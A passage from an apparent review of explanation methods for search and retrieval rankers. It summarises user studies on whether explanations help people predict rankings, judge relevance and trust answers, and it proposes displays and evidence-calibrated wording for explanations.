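An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless because nobody understands it. Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do.

Chowdhury and colleagues showed 30 people sets of five short passages with a bar chart of the important words, and asked them to put the passages in the ranker's order. With RankSHAP's charts the average tau was 0.56, or 78% of pairs in the right order. With random charts it was 0.23, or about 62%. People evidently used their own sense of the topic, which helped even when the chart was meaningless. With RankingSHAP's charts the average was 0.52, too close to 0.56 for a study of this size to reliably separate the two methods.

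The participants had an explanation for every set they ordered, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything about the next search. The clinicians who read SAE descriptions and the annotators who read METEORA's rationales also had the explanation available.

A stricter test would show one group 20 past searches with explanations, and a second group the same searches and results without them. Both groups would then predict, without explanations, which of two chunks the retriever ranked higher for each new query. In half of these pairs, the less relevant chunk should be the one that won, because otherwise people can do well by choosing the more relevant one. If the first group does better on those pairs, the explanations helped people learn something about the retriever's mistakes. This might be a rule of thumb, such as "shorter chunks win", but a rule that predicts new mistakes is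 still useful to a developer.

### What explanations do for people who search

Rahimi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that explanations help people judge relevance. They showed participants five results, only one of which matched a described need. The results had either ordinary snippets alone or snippets plus a short phrase about what each document covers. For the query "Obamacare", such a phrase might be "impacts on medicare tax". With the phrases, participants agreed on the relevant document in 23% more cases and took seven seconds less on average.

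The researchers simulated both the results and the explanatory phrases from sections of Wikipedia articles, so the phrases did not come from a working system. More importantly, such a phrase describes the document rather than the ranker. This may not matter much to users. Rahimi and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people get little from explanations of matching words, which they can already see.

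Gains in search speed and trust are less certain. *SSE* (2023) compared 44 people using an explainable search engine with 56 using an ordinary one. The first group spent less time per query (5.4 minutes against 6.8) but made more queries and took slightly longer overall. Individual times varied so much that the difference per query could easily be due to chance. In *Local Explanations for Clinical Search Engine results* (2021), participants ranked search engines with explanations higher for trust and for the search experience, but only the differences in experience were statistically significant (p = 0.04, against 0.29 for trust).

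Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions. Random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five links raised trust no more than one did.

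Participants hovered over the citations to check them in only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and when they did, they tended to trust the answer less. Even the relevant links were not the answers' real sources. The researchers found them by web search after ChatGPT had written the answers, so readers were responding to the appearance of sourcing.

Truthful explanations can help people trust the better of two answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people two answers to the same question, one of them deliberately worse, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed the same answers with explanations that listed the supporting passages, linked each claim to its source or mentioned what the answer left out. People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

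That is nearly double, but still only 55%. Some participants preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion. The study also had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The explanations stated that a weak answer had "no traceable origin", which a system could do only if it had already identified the answer as weak.

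Both experiments used answers and their sources, so they don't directly test reasons for a ranking. Still, they suggest that asking people whether they trust a system more is a poor test of its explanations. A better study would include wrong selections, such as choosing the chunk on employees' leave for a question about contractors, and measure whether the explanation makes people trust wrong selections less and right ones more.

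### What to show, and how to word it

People seldom check links, so a user should see the passage itself next to the answer, with a short note on what it covers, such as "covers employees; doesn't mention contractors". People interviewed for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) also wanted to know whether a source was reputable and whether someone had paid for its ranking, neither of which appears in a breakdown of cosine similarity.

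The display for a developer should include the full comparison between the two documents, with a row for everything the named features don't cover. It should also show whether the explanation describes the live retriever or a substitute. A button that removes a feature and reruns the search would let the developer test a suspicion immediately.

An auditor needs the evidence behind the explanation method: the number of pairs and their selection method, the results for the random baselines, the size of the score gaps, and both the 120 reversals and the 80 pairs that the method failed to explain.

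An explanation's wording should depend on which tests it has passed. "Archer ranked above Bright because it concerns leaving early" is a causal claim, and a table of parts that add up to the score doesn't justify it.

| What the tests found | Wording they support |
|---|---|
| The parts add up, and nobody has tried removal | "This method assigns 0.34 of Archer's score of 0.80 to leaving early." |
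| Removal reversed this pair, and a matched random removal didn't | "When we removed the passages on leaving early, Archer fell below Bright." |
| Removal worked on other pairs, but nobody has tried it on this one | "Leaving early is the likely reason. In 200 similar pairs, removing the cited feature reversed 60%, and removing a random one reversed 15%." |
| Removal didn't reverse this pair | "Archer matched the query on leaving early, but we haven't found what put it above Bright." |

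None of these sentences implies that Archer is still good law, so a lawyer should see a separate note on that. The last wording will disappoint whoever asked, but an engineer who reads it will know to keep looking, which they wouldn't learn from a confident guess.
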